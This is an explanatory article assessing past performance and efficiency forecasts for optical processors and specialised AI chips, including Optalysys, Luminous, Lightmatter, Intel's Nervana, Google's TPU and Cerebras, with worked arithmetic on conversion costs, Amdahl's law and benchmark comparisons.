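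### How light multiplies a matrix

When two light waves overlap, their heights add, an effect called interference. Two crests make a higher crest, while a crest and a trough cancel. An optical processor can use interference to add numbers, representing the size of each number by the height of a wave and a minus sign by shifting the wave so that its troughs fall where its crests would have been.

A Mach-Zehnder interferometer uses interference to mix two beams in adjustable proportions. It combines and splits the beams, delays the light on one path by a fraction of a wavelength, then combines and splits them again. If the delay corresponds to an angle θ, the result is

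output 1 = cos θ × input 1 − sin θ × input 2

output 2 = sin θ × input 1 + cos θ × input 2

With cos θ = 0.6 and sin θ = 0.8, inputs of 2 and 1 give outputs of 0.4 and 2.2. The light's passage through the device performs four multiplications and two additions. A beam's power is the square of its height, so the total power is 5 both before and after, and in an ideal device the arithmetic uses no energy.

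Mathematically, the interferometer rotates a list of two numbers. Any matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation, so a large enough grid of interferometers can multiply by any matrix, as Cartlidge explains in *Photonic Computing for Sale*. In 2017 a group at MIT used such a grid to recognise spoken vowels. The companies Lightmatter and Lightelligence grew out of that work.

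The main attraction of optical processors is that they can save energy. To multiply a vector by an N-by-N matrix, a digital chip has to switch transistors for each of the N² multiplications, while an optical chip spends most of its energy on the N inputs and N outputs. Beams of different colours can also pass through the same circuit at once, each carrying its own data. Speed is less of an advantage, because light in a chip travels at 30% to 50% of its speed in empty space, about as fast as a signal in a well-designed wire (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026, *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*).

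### Where the cost comes back

Those inputs start as digital numbers in electronic memory, and the outputs have to return there. One converter turns each number into a voltage that controls a beam, and another turns the detected light back into a number. Suppose a chip multiplies B lists of N numbers by the same matrix. It does B × N² multiplications and converts B × N inputs and B × N outputs. It also has to set N² weights, each of which needs a conversion. Dividing conversions by multiplications gives

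conversions per multiplication = 2/N + 1/B

The table shows the inverse, the number of multiplications the chip gets from each conversion.

| Matrix size | Weights used once (B = 1) | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 64 × 64 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 31 |
| 128 × 128 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 60 |

Optical hardware therefore needs large matrices whose weights rarely change. A language model generating text for one user is close to the worst case, because it uses each weight once per token. A chip could avoid reloading weights by holding the whole model, but a single large matrix in GPT-3 would fill 36,864 circuits of size 128 by 128. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that no practical optical memory exists, so even a perfect optical multiplier would have to wait for data from electronic memory.

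A larger matrix also needs more laser power. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimate that each interferometer loses about 5% of the light, and that a beam passes through up to N + 1 of them in an N-by-N grid. About 3% of the light gets through a 64-by-64 grid, but only 0.1% gets through a 128-by-128 grid. Doubling N therefore takes at least 30 times as much laser power per beam.

Precision costs energy too. In the model that Zhu and colleagues use, a converter's power is

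P = F × 2^b × f

where b is the number of bits, f is the number of conversions per second and F measures the quality of the converter. Each extra bit doubles the power, so an 8-bit converter needs 16 times as much as a 4-bit one. Noise and temperature drift typically limit optical hardware to 4 to 8 bits anyway, according to *Beyond Silicon* (2026).

The trend towards shorter number formats in AI should help optical chips more than digital ones. Going from 8 bits to 4 cuts the energy of a conversion to a sixteenth. It cuts the energy of a digital multiplication only to a quarter, if that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as Ho and colleagues assumed.

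Beams of light pass through each other without interacting. That suits addition, but not steps such as softmax, whose outputs are not weighted sums of their inputs. Most designs use electronic circuits for those steps, which requires another round of conversions between light and electrical signals.

### Optalysys: 17.1 exaflops by 2020

Optalysys, a British company, began with a different optical method, shining lasers through liquid-crystal displays so that the light from all the pixels interfered to form a Fourier transform. A Fourier transform breaks a pattern down into waves of different lengths, and engineers use it to simulate fluids and search for matching patterns.

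In 2014 Nick New, founder and chief executive of Optalysys, said the company would launch an "optical solver supercomputer" in 2017. According to Laser Focus World's *Start-up Optalysys aims to demo gigaFLOPS-scale optical processor in January 2015*, the machine would start at over 9 petaflops (9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) and reach 17.1 exaflops (1.71 × 10¹⁹) by 2020. Optalysys estimated that a desktop machine performing several exaflops would cost £2,100 a year to run. Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer, performed 0.034 exaflops and cost about 6,000 times as much to run.

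In 2015, Optalysys demonstrated a prototype that ran at the equivalent of 320 gigaflops, or 3.2 × 10¹¹ operations a second. insideHPC's *Optalysys Develops Prototype Optical Processing System* shows that the company kept its 2017 target and now spoke of "multiple exaFLOPs by 2020". Getting from the prototype to 17.1 exaflops required a 53-million-fold increase, which is nearly 26 doublings in about five years, or one every two and a half months. The speed of the fastest supercomputers was doubling about every year and a half.

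"Equivalent" here means that a digital computer would need 320 billion operations a second to get the same result; the machine did not perform that many separate operations. A digital Fourier transform of n points takes about 5n × log₂ n operations, which grows only slightly faster than n. To become 53 million times faster by this count, the machine would have had to process tens of millions of times as many pixels a second. Displays and cameras were not improving nearly that fast.

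No such product appeared in 2017. In 2018 Optalysys ran a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits with just over 70% accuracy, as Feldman (2018) reported in *Optalysys Claims AI Breakthrough Using Optical Processing Technology*. LeNet had passed 99% on the same digits twenty years earlier. Optalysys called its own result a "hugely significant leap forward" and said the optical hardware was several orders of magnitude faster than electronics.

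Optalysys then switched its hardware from displays to silicon chips that handle light, and its market from supercomputing to fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. This takes roughly a million times as many operations as ordinary processing, but Fourier transforms can speed up much of the work. New told Cartlidge that the chips should be about 500 times faster than the best electronic ones and would reach the market in 2025 if all went well.

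Optalysys launched a product in June 2025. Its *LightLocker Node Product Brief* (2025) describes a Dell server with three AMD cards based on FPGAs, digital chips that a customer can reconfigure with software. The specification lists no optical processor. Optalysys says the server beats GPUs on speed, energy and cost for encrypted blockchain transactions, but any such advantage comes from conventional silicon. A 2026 poster by Friel, Hales and colleagues, *Achieving 128-bits of Security on the Optalysys Accelerator for TFHE*, describes the company's optical components as still "under development".

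Optalysys missed the 2017 and 2020 targets, and no other company has built a desktop machine of that speed. It met the 2025 date only by leaving out the technology that was supposed to make the product 500 times faster. The company still raised another $31 million from investors in early 2026, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Optalysys Raises US$31M to Bring Photonics to the Cloud* (2026).

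### Luminous: one chip for 3,000 boards

Chowdhry (2019) reported in *How Luminous Computing Plans To Use Light To Make AI Faster* that Luminous Computing, a Californian startup backed by Bill Gates, planned to ship a single chip that would replace 3,000 of Google's TPU boards. Google rated its boards of the time at 180 trillion or 420 trillion operations a second, depending on the generation. The Luminous chip would therefore have needed to run at 0.5 to 1.3 exaflops, 550 to 1,300 times as fast as Nvidia's H100, which was released three years later.

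Luminous's chief technology officer told MIT Technology Review that its current prototype was a thousand times more energy-efficient than other leading AI chips, and the company's website announced, "We've figured it out." Dirk Englund, an MIT professor who advised its competitor Lightmatter, warned that Luminous might struggle to manage all the lasers and modulators an optical chip needs once it scaled up production. Luminous gave no delivery date in the announcement, so strictly speaking its claim could never be proved wrong.

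By March 2022 Luminous had given up on computing with light. Its chief executive, Marcus Gomez, told The Next Platform that "compute is not the problem" and called optical computing "a really cool science project". Luminous planned instead to build a whole AI supercomputer from digital chips connected by light. According to the article, the change came soon after January 2019, so the company may have dropped the 3,000-board chip within months of announcing it.

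Gomez estimated that an Nvidia A100 spends only 10% to 20% of its time computing and most of the rest moving data. By Amdahl's law, that would rule out the original plan. If computing takes 20% of the time, even an infinitely fast optical multiplier would make the whole task only 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as fast. If light instead made the other 80% ten times as fast, the whole task would run 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast.

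Gomez had a reason to give a low estimate, because by then he was selling a way to speed up communication. Ivanov and colleagues had found that matrix multiplication took 61% of the time when they trained BERT on an older GPU. The two figures may be compatible, since a GPU's arithmetic units also wait for data during a matrix multiplication, and large clusters spend more time on communication. But even with f = 0.61, the maximum speedup would be about 2.6, so a chip that sped up only matrix multiplication could not have replaced 3,000 boards at any plausible value of f.

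Under the new plan, Luminous expected to have production systems for sale within 24 months. Gomez said these might let customers train models 100 to 1,000 times larger than they could on any other hardware available in the next five years.

In May 2023, Luminous still had no commercial product, according to Futuriom's *Profile* (2023). Later that year, three former employees launched Enosemi, which licensed Luminous's optical designs. In the launch announcement on Design & Reuse, Gomez said Luminous had other products "coming to market soon". There is no sign that Luminous delivered a system by the March 2024 deadline or since, and it seems to have wound down without announcing that it was closing.

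Part of Luminous's work continued elsewhere. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, bought Enosemi in May 2025 to develop optical connections for AI systems, as *AMD gets into co-packaged optics with Enosemi deal* (2025) reports. If those systems succeed, AMD will have fulfilled part of Luminous's second forecast but none of the first.

### Why light makes a better wire than a calculator

Optical links avoid most of the problems that limit optical arithmetic. A link carries digital data, so in the simplest case its detector only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1. An 8-bit analog multiplication can have 256 output levels, so noise too small to disturb the link can easily change the result.

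Conversion is also less of a drawback when light is used to move data than when it is used to compute. Data leaving a chip already needs circuits to drive it down a wire, and these use more energy as speed and distance increase. Optical converters replace some of that energy use, whereas in an optical multiplier they add energy use that a digital multiplier doesn't have. Zhu and colleagues regard light as the established solution for moving data, but say it is unclear when optical computing gives a whole system a lasting advantage.

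### Lightmatter: three times the speed, seven times the efficiency

Lightmatter made more modest claims than Luminous and got much further. In its launch announcement, published in insideHPC's *Lightmatter Introduces Optical Processor to Speed Compute for Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the company promised "orders of magnitude" less energy per chip. In May 2021 it said a server with its Envise chips ran BERT three times faster and seven times more efficiently than an Nvidia DGX-A100, a server with eight A100 GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Light-based AI chip startup Lightmatter raises $80M round backed by GV* (2021).

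This claim specifies a metric, a baseline and a task, and it describes a whole server, but it lacked independent confirmation. The Next Platform noted that year that Lightmatter had published no results from MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark, and relied on internal tests.

The efficiency multiple largely follows from the speed multiple. Lightmatter's server drew 3 kilowatts, compared with 6.5 for Nvidia's, so running three times as fast made it 6.5 times as efficient, close to the advertised seven.

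Sources disagree on how many chips that server had. SiliconANGLE wrote that it had four, which would make each Envise chip six times as fast as an A100. The Next Platform described a "4U" server (a measure of height) with 16, which would make each chip 1.5 times as fast. Sixteen fits the power figures better, and the "four" may be a misreading of "4U".

Lightmatter planned to use its new funding to build a first batch of chips for early customers, including operators of large data centres. Its chief executive, Nicholas Harris, later told Cartlidge that the company had realised it "would hit a wall" because it could not feed data to the processor quickly enough. It had therefore also developed Passage, a product for connecting chips with light.

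### The 2025 results

*Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2025) describes a Lightmatter processor running BERT, the image recogniser ResNet and a program that plays Atari games. The models needed no retraining, and their accuracy was close to that of 32-bit digital hardware. This was an advance on earlier optical processors, which had managed only simple benchmarks. The accuracy is partly due to a number format in which each block of numbers shares a scale factor, so that the few bits available cover the range the block uses.

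The processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, according to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025). That is about 0.82 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia rates the A100, released in 2020, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 400 watts, or 0.78 trillion per joule. The optical processor was therefore about as efficient as the A100 and about a fifth as fast.

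These results don't strictly disprove the 2021 claim, because they are peak figures for chips and the claim was about servers running BERT, where a GPU may fall well short of its peak. But for this processor to be seven times as efficient as an A100, it would have to run at its full rated speed while the A100 ran at about 15% of its rated speed.

Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* now advertises 262 trillion operations per watt, more than 300 times what the 2025 figures imply. Because 262 is exactly four times 65.5 and the processor has four optical chips, the figure may be a total speed given in the wrong unit.

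It is also unclear how much of the arithmetic this processor does with light. Lightmatter says that interference performs the calculation, but Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues classify the design as "optical broadcast with electronic weighting and accumulation", meaning that light distributes the inputs and electronic circuits multiply and add them. Harris had told Cartlidge in 2022 that the few interferometers left in Envise did no processing. If that classification is right, Lightmatter had begun to use light mainly for communication even inside its processor.

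### A miss, a partial success or both?

Lightmatter's claim was wrong as a forecast about a product. Four years later, Envise was not on general sale, and the published processor did not have the promised advantage. When the company introduced its 2025 results, it noted that the problem to solve today was connecting millions of chips, and that it was "fully committed" to this. Its current roadmap puts optical computing in 2030 or later. The date has slipped by about nine years in five years, faster than the date for HP's memristor.

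The project is a partial success as research, because an unconventional processor ran standard neural networks accurately. Lightmatter has also done very well as a business. Investors valued it at $4.4 billion in 2024, and at a conference in late 2025 it showed four racks of production hardware for connecting chips. That business success should not count towards its main prediction, though, because customers still don't have the more efficient processor it forecast.

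### Optical computing in late 2026

Investors have rarely been keener on optical processors. Olix, a two-year-old London startup, raised $312 million in August at a valuation of $3.3 billion, triple its value in February (Dina, 2026, *A 25-year-old’s UK chip startup Olix triples to $3.3bn*). Its backers include the chip designer Arm and the British government. Olix promises an optical AI chip that avoids the components in shortest supply, which would give it a commercial advantage during a shortage even if the chip were no faster than a GPU. The company has not yet shown publicly that it can deliver such a chip.

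Lightelligence, the other company to grow out of the MIT work, listed its shares in Hong Kong in April. They rose 384% on the first day, giving the company a value of about $10.4 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's Xizhi Tech Pops in Hong Kong Trading Debut*. That is more than 650 times its 2025 revenue of 106 million yuan (about $16 million). It lost 1.34 billion yuan the same year.

The German company Q.ANT gave the best recent demonstration. In November it ran a language model on an optical processor and an AMD GPU together, with the optical processor performing Fourier transforms in place of a layer of attention, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* (2026). This avoids the problem of changing weights, because a Fourier transform always uses the same matrix. But replacing attention changes the model, so a fair test would have to compare text quality as well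 as speed and energy use. Q.ANT describes the energy savings only as potential.

Lightelligence said its 2021 processor, PACE, solved the max-cut optimisation problem more than 100 times faster than leading GPUs. Harris, a competitor, told Cartlidge that doing this at scale would be "sort of like claiming you can do cold fusion". Max-cut is closely related to the problems D-Wave's annealers handle, and D-Wave's history suggests that the size of the speedup may depend on which program the GPUs were running.

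Delivered systems are much rarer. Q.ANT has a pilot with the hosting company IONOS that lets programmers use optical hardware, and it plans to sell commercial systems with its newest processors in the second half of 2027. Lightelligence sells optical computing cards, but 79% of its 2025 revenue came from optical connections, according to Caixin Global's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). All its other products, including the cards, brought in about 22 million yuan ($3 million). The 2025 market for optical computing products was 63.7 million yuan, about the price of 300 H100s, according to the company's prospectus as cited in Tiger Brokers' *Xi Zhi Technology Passes Hong Kong Exchange Hearing*.

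Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimate that designs with tiny optical rings could reach up to 15 trillion operations per joule, and grids of interferometers up to 10 trillion, including the energy used by converters and lasers. Reaching 15 trillion would require matrices larger than 100 by 100 and weights that hold their settings without power. Nvidia's B200, a GPU from 2024, already reaches about 4.5 trillion at 8-bit precision and 9 trillion at 4-bit. At the upper estimate, an optical chip would be 1.7 to 3.3 times as efficient as the B200, before counting the energy needed to fetch data from memory.

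Using many colours of light at once could raise the speed further. Large commercial processors do not yet do this, according to *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (2026). Adding colours leaves less light for each one, and the amplifiers that restore it add noise, which again lowers the precision.

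## Specialised digital chips: Intel's Nervana, Google's TPU and Cerebras

Specialised digital chips use ordinary transistors, and their designers can order them from an existing factory, whereas makers of optical processors struggled to build a complete machine. The chips gain speed by arranging the transistors for matrix multiplication and leaving out circuits that neural networks don't need. Intel's 2016 forecast for such chips should have been fairly safe if unfamiliar physics were the main reason hardware forecasts fail.

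### Intel's hundredfold promise

In August 2016 Intel bought Nervana Systems, a two-year-old startup with 48 employees, reportedly for more than $350 million. Nervana had promised to deliver a chip in 2017 that would train neural networks ten times faster than GPUs (Feldman, 2016, *Intel Buys Deep Learning Specialist Nervana to Boost AI Portfolio*).

In its November announcement three months later, Intel raised the promise to "a 100-fold increase in performance" before the end of the decade, quoting Diane Bryant, who ran its data-centre business. It also stated the goal as cutting training time by up to 100 times within three years, "compared to GPU solutions". Intel did not specify the network or the type and number of GPUs.

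Naveen Rao, a Nervana co-founder who was then leading Intel's AI work, told The Next Platform to expect a tenfold gain in the coming year and a hundredfold gain by 2020, from silicon, software and algorithms combined. That was extremely ambitious, since a hundredfold gain takes almost ten years at the 1.6-fold a year that AI chips have averaged since 2015.

Intel planned to supply its first Nervana chip, Lake Crest, to key customers in late 2017. That October its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said it would ship by the end of the year and that later generations put Intel "on track to exceed" the hundredfold goal. But Feldman pointed out in *Intel Will Ship First Neural Network Chip This Year* (2017) that Nvidia and Google had essentially achieved Nervana's original tenfold gain already. Nvidia's new V100 GPU could do 120 trillion operations a second on neural networks, compared with about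 21 trillion for the P100 of 2016.

In May 2018, Rao (2018) called Lake Crest a prototype and said the first commercial chip, Spring Crest, would come in 2019. Lake Crest had reached about 38 trillion operations a second on large matrices, and Rao expected Spring Crest to train networks three to four times as fast as Lake Crest. If matrix speed rose by the same factor, Spring Crest would do 114 to 152 trillion operations a second, or five to seven times the P100's rated speed.

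Rao reasonably objected to comparisons of rated speeds, because a chip can reach its maximum only if its memory keeps up. But even if a P100 ran at half its rated speed, Spring Crest would have been only 11 to 14 times as fast. Software and algorithms would have had to provide a further speedup of about seven times, and Nvidia's customers could have used many of the same improvements.

Intel launched Spring Crest as the NNP-T in November 2019. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Axes Nervana Just Two Months After Launch* called the launch "much-delayed". In December Intel bought Habana Labs, an Israeli maker of competing AI chips, for about $2 billion, and at the end of January 2020 it stopped developing the NNP-T. Intel said in a statement quoted by Data Center Dynamics that a single chip design and set of software would let its engineers work faster. The analyst Peter Rutten told TechTarget that Intel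 was already a few years behind.

Intel's date for a commercial chip had slipped by about two years over a three-year period, or roughly 0.7 years per year, while HP's date for the memristor slipped by about a year per year. Using familiar physics therefore seems to have helped Intel finish a product, though not one that could compete. Habana's chips did not make Intel's plan succeed either. In 2024, Intel said it would miss its target of $500 million in sales of them that year.

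### An independent test of training speed

Intel didn't name a task, so anyone judging its prediction has to choose one. The best documented is training the image-recognition model ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. Research groups were already competing to do this fastest, and in 2018 a coalition of companies and universities made it part of MLPerf, a set of standard tests.

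Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* why MLPerf measures the time a system needs to train a network to a set accuracy, which for ResNet-50 was initially 74.9%. A test of images processed per second would miss two effects. Less precise arithmetic makes each step faster but can leave the finished network less accurate, and this may show only late in training. Large machines also process more images at once, and the network then needs more passes through the data. Processing 16,000 images at a time instead of about 4,000 raised the number of passes from 64 to over 80 and the total arithmetic by 30%.

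In MLPerf's main division everyone trains the same network, and participants publish their code so that others can check it. The results also show whether customers can buy or rent the system, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). The main weakness is that companies choose whether to take part and in which tests. AIwire's *Nvidia, Google Tie in Second MLPerf Training ‘At-Scale’ Round* (2019) and *Nvidia Dominates Latest MLPerf Training Benchmark Results* (2020) report that Intel entered its ordinary processors in 2019 and 2020. Intel never entered the Nervana training chip.

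### Did anyone else deliver the hundredfold?

The table shows how long various machines took to train ResNet-50. Most of these figures come from Yamazaki, Kasagi and colleagues (2019), *Yet Another Accelerated SGD*. The Intel result is from *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (2017), the eight-V100 result from Mattson and colleagues, and the 2020 TPU result from Kumar, Bradbury and colleagues (2020), *Exploring the Limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs*. Nvidia submitted the A100 result to MLPerf in 2020. Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the training time in hours.

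| Year | Chips | Training time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 Nvidia P100 | 29 hours | 232 |
| 2017 | 256 Nvidia P100 | 1 hour | 256 |
| 2017 | 2,048 Intel Xeon | 20 minutes | 683 |
| 2017 | 1,024 Nvidia P100 | 15 minutes | 256 |
| 2018 | 8 Nvidia V100 | 135 minutes | 18 |
| 2018 | 1,024 Google TPU v3 | 1.8 minutes | 31 |
| 2019 | 2,048 Nvidia V100 | 75 seconds | 42 |
| 2020 | 4,096 Google TPU v3 | 28 seconds | 32 |
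| 2020 | 8 Nvidia A100 | 40 minutes | 5.3 |

Training time fell from 29 hours to 28 seconds, a factor of about 3,700. Google's machine had 512 times as many chips as the one that took 29 hours, so speed per chip rose only about sevenfold (512 × 7.2 ≈ 3,700).

That understates how much chips improved, because very large machines waste some of their capacity. Kumar and colleagues needed 88 passes through the data when they processed 65,536 images at a time, compared with 44 at about 4,000. Their chips also spent 22% of each step combining results. Servers with eight GPUs avoid most of this waste, and they trained 13 times faster with V100s than with P100s, and 44 times faster with A100s than with P100s. The A100's rated speed is about 15 times the P100's, so the remaining factor of roughly three came from software, shorter number formats and better training methods.

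Whether Intel's prediction came true therefore depends on what it meant by "GPU solutions". If the comparison is between any machine and a server with eight P100s, the hundredfold speedup came in 2017, when a Japanese team used 1,024 P100s to train the network 116 times as fast. This reading is too lenient, because the team simply used more of the same GPUs. Intel's ordinary Xeon processors also came close, at 87 times the server's speed, but used three times as many chip-hours as the P100s.

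If both machines must have the same number of chips, the table shows no hundredfold gain. The largest gain by the end of 2020 was 44-fold. Reaching a hundredfold would require a further 2.3-fold gain, which would take less than two years at 1.6-fold a year.

Intel's forecast should count as missed, because Intel delivered the gain on neither reading. Other companies met the lenient version early and got almost halfway to the strict one. The strict reading is closer to what Intel's audience would have understood, since Intel was announcing new processors, not larger clusters. Although the forecast was a poor guide to whose chips to buy, it was still useful for planning around how much faster training would become.

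More recent claims of large speedups need the same check. In July 2019 Google reported MLPerf results up to 62 times better than those of seven months earlier, and attributed the improvement to "additional scale and software optimizations". Google Cloud's comparison of systems of similar size is a better measure of progress in the chips themselves. In that comparison, TPU v4 was on average 2.7 times as fast as its predecessor, TPU v3.

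### Google's first TPU

Google announced its first TPU in May 2016, after using it in its data centres for about a year. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) traces the chip to a 2013 projection that Google would need twice as many data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google set out to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and took 15 months to get from design to use.

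The TPU contains a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, which work on 8-bit whole numbers and each hold one weight. Inputs enter from the left and pass from one multiplier to the next, while the products add up on their way down the columns. The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it 256 times, which saves energy because reading a large memory takes far more energy than arithmetic. Each of the 65,536 multipliers does two operations per cycle, so at 700 million cycles a second the chip can do at most 92 trillion operations a second. Its control circuits take up only 2% of the chip.

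Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six networks that represented 95% of the inference work in Google's data centres. They compared it with Intel's Haswell processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, which Google was using at the time. Weighted by how often Google used each network, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the Haswell and 15 times as fast as the K80. Its advantage over the K80 ranged from none on one network to 60-fold on another. On four of the six, slow memory limited the TPU's speed.

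Part of the TPU's advantage came from a limit on response time. For one network, 99% of answers had to arrive within 7 milliseconds. GPUs work best on large groups of requests, and under this limit the K80 reached only 37% of its maximum throughput, while the TPU reached 80% of its own.

Google's headline claim was that the TPU was 30 to 80 times as energy-efficient as contemporary chips, but this left out the host server that every TPU needs. With the host included, a TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a K80 server. That is still an unusually large gain for a whole system. Google did not publish its prices, but if power is a fair stand-in for cost, the gain also exceeded the tenfold goal.

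Google's success should not simply be counted among the forecasts that came true, because Google revealed its tenfold goal only after reaching it. Companies rarely publish internal goals they missed, so including goals revealed afterwards would make the base rate too high.

### Was the K80 a fair comparator?

By the time Google published its results in 2017, the K80 was two generations old. Ian Buck of Nvidia told The Next Platform's *Does Google’s TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* that Nvidia had designed the K80's architecture in 2009. Nvidia offered its newer P40, which handles 8-bit numbers as the TPU does, as a better comparison. It said the P40 was up to 26 times as fast as the K80 and twice as fast as the TPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google’s TPU*.

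By Nvidia's figures, the TPU still did more work per watt. The P40 is rated at 250 watts and the TPU at 75, so a P40 running twice as fast as the TPU would do only 60% as much work per watt. Jouppi and colleagues also replied that nobody could buy a P40 in early 2015, and that the TPU would have been about three times as fast with the K80's type of memory.

The K80 was the right chip to compare with the TPU when judging Google's decision to build it, but a buyer in 2017 needed a comparison with the P40. Within about two years, the TPU went from being 15 times as fast as Nvidia's chip to half as fast, because Nvidia had adopted 8-bit arithmetic, one of the TPU's main advantages. Specialised digital designs are especially vulnerable to this, since a competitor with access to the same factories can copy a good idea in its next chip.

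Jouppi and colleagues conceded that the comparison with Intel's processor also favoured the TPU. Most of the programs on the Intel chip used numbers longer than 8 bits, and converting them all to 8 bits might have cut the TPU's advantage in performance per watt from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

Google kept its lead by developing new TPUs quickly. It now trains its Gemini models on them and rents them to other companies, including Anthropic. Google had an advantage over Intel because it was its own first customer. It knew which programs the chip had to run and could adapt them itself. Intel had to persuade other companies to move their software from GPUs, and Rao told The Next Platform that software took ten times as much effort as hardware.

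### Cerebras and the wafer-sized chip

Factories print dozens of chips on a disc of silicon called a wafer and cut them apart. Gene Amdahl, whose 1967 argument became Amdahl's law, founded Trilogy Systems in 1980 to build a mainframe computer from much larger chips, several centimetres across. Trilogy raised about $230 million but gave up on the chips in 1984 after struggling with manufacturing faults and heat.

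Faults are a problem because their number grows with area. If a factory leaves D random defects per square centimetre, the chance that a chip of area A has none is

P = e^(−D × A)

Assuming a D of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a large GPU of 8 square centimetres has a 45% chance of having no defects. In August 2019 the Californian startup Cerebras unveiled a chip of 462 square centimetres, cut as a single square from a whole wafer. At the same defect rate, a chip of that size would have 46 defects on average and about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of having none.

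Cerebras therefore designed the chip to work despite defects. It has 400,000 small, nearly identical cores, so 46 defects would disable only about 0.01% of them, and the chip can route data around the disabled cores to spare ones. Engineers had other reasons to doubt the chip in 2019. It needed about 15 kilowatts and water cooling, silicon and circuit boards expand by different amounts as they warm up, and customers would have to adapt their software. Cerebras solved these problems well enough to deliver systems that year. In 2021 and 2024 it introduced new versions of the same size with more cores.

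Cerebras's headline comparisons with GPUs were much less informative. The company advertised 3,000 times as much on-chip memory as the leading GPU and 10,000 times the memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. The first figure left out the GPU's main memory, which sits outside the chip and held up to 32 gigabytes, compared with 18 gigabytes on the Cerebras wafer. The second compared the wafer's on-chip memory with that same external memory. Neither figure measured speed on a real task. A Cerebras employee co-wrote MLPerf's founding paper, but Kumar and colleagues do not list Cerebras among the participants in the 2020 round.

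The bandwidth proved more useful for inference, which Cerebras began selling as a cloud service in 2024. To write one token for one user, a chip has to read every weight, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the model

A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, which limits it to about 210 tokens a second for one user. Cerebras reported 1,800 tokens a second, about nine times as many, on a chip with over 6,000 times the bandwidth. The gain is real, but several GPUs can share a model to answer faster, and one GPU can serve many users at once. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights needs 140 gigabytes, so it takes four of Cerebras's 2024 chips, which hold 44 gigabytes each.

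Cerebras is now a listed company with large customers, and it has signed deals with Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Microsoft. In the third quarter of 2026, its core revenue, which leaves out some accounting adjustments, rose 70% to $230.9 million (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*). Revenue from cloud and other services more than tripled to $142 million, while hardware sales fell from $97 million to $69 million (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026*).

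Cerebras still loses money. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 20%, below the 35.7% that analysts expected, according to Yicai (2026). It has $26 billion of unfilled orders, a significant part of them from OpenAI. That is about 27 times the revenue it expects for 2026, so its commercial success still depends mostly on future sales. Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter a year earlier was about $57 billion, roughly 250 times Cerebras's current quarterly revenue.

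### Graphcore and Groq

Two other startups founded in 2016 also relied on fast memory inside the chip. One of them, Britain's Graphcore, designed chips for training and inference. AIwire's *Latest MLPerf Results See Intel, Graphcore, Google Increase Their Presence Behind Nvidia* (2021) reports that Graphcore entered MLPerf in June 2021, in a round where only Nvidia submitted results for all eight tests. A Graphcore system with 16 chips trained ResNet-50 in about 37 minutes, slightly less time than eight Nvidia A100s had needed a year earlier. Graphcore argued that its system was cheaper, but few customers switched.

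Jonathan Ross, who had worked on the first TPU, founded Groq in California to make chips for fast inference. Like Cerebras, it offered very short response times, but it needed many chips to hold a large model.

| Project | Main aim | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nervana | faster training for Intel's customers | Intel cancelled the training chip in 2020 |
| Google TPU | cheaper inference for Google's own services | in wide use, now also for training |
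| Cerebras | faster training, later fast inference | growing but unprofitable |
| Graphcore | training and inference | SoftBank bought the company in 2024 |
| Groq | fast inference | Nvidia licensed its technology in 2025 |

SoftBank reportedly paid about $600 million for Graphcore, less than investors had put in and far below its 2020 valuation of $2.8 billion. Nvidia reportedly agreed to pay about $20 billion to license Groq's technology, and also hired Ross and other leaders. Groq's investors did very well, although its chips had taken only a tiny share of the market from GPUs. A forecast that Groq would overtake Nvidia would have been wrong, even though its technology was valuable.

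## Two claims still open: IBM's thousandfold by 2029 and Extropic's ten-thousandfold

Intel's deadline for its hundredfold gain passed about six years ago, but two larger claims are still open. In 2019 IBM set out to make AI hardware 1,000 times more efficient within a decade, but it didn't specify what hardware it would compare against. In 2025 Extropic, an American startup, said its chips could generate images with about 10,000 times less energy than GPUs. It gave no deadline.

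### IBM's target and its arithmetic

In February 2019 IBM announced a research centre for AI hardware in Albany, New York. Khare (2019), in *IBM Launches Research Collaboration Center to Drive Next-Generation AI Hardware*, wrote that the centre's technologies would "help pave a path" to a thousandfold gain in "performance efficiency" within ten years. The first was a digital core that saves energy by calculating with shorter, less exact numbers, and the second was an analog core that calculates inside its memory. AIwire's *IBM Bets $2B Seeking 1000X AI Hardware Performance Boost* put the investment at $2 billion and reported, without Khare's hedge, that the centre's work would "deliver" the gain.

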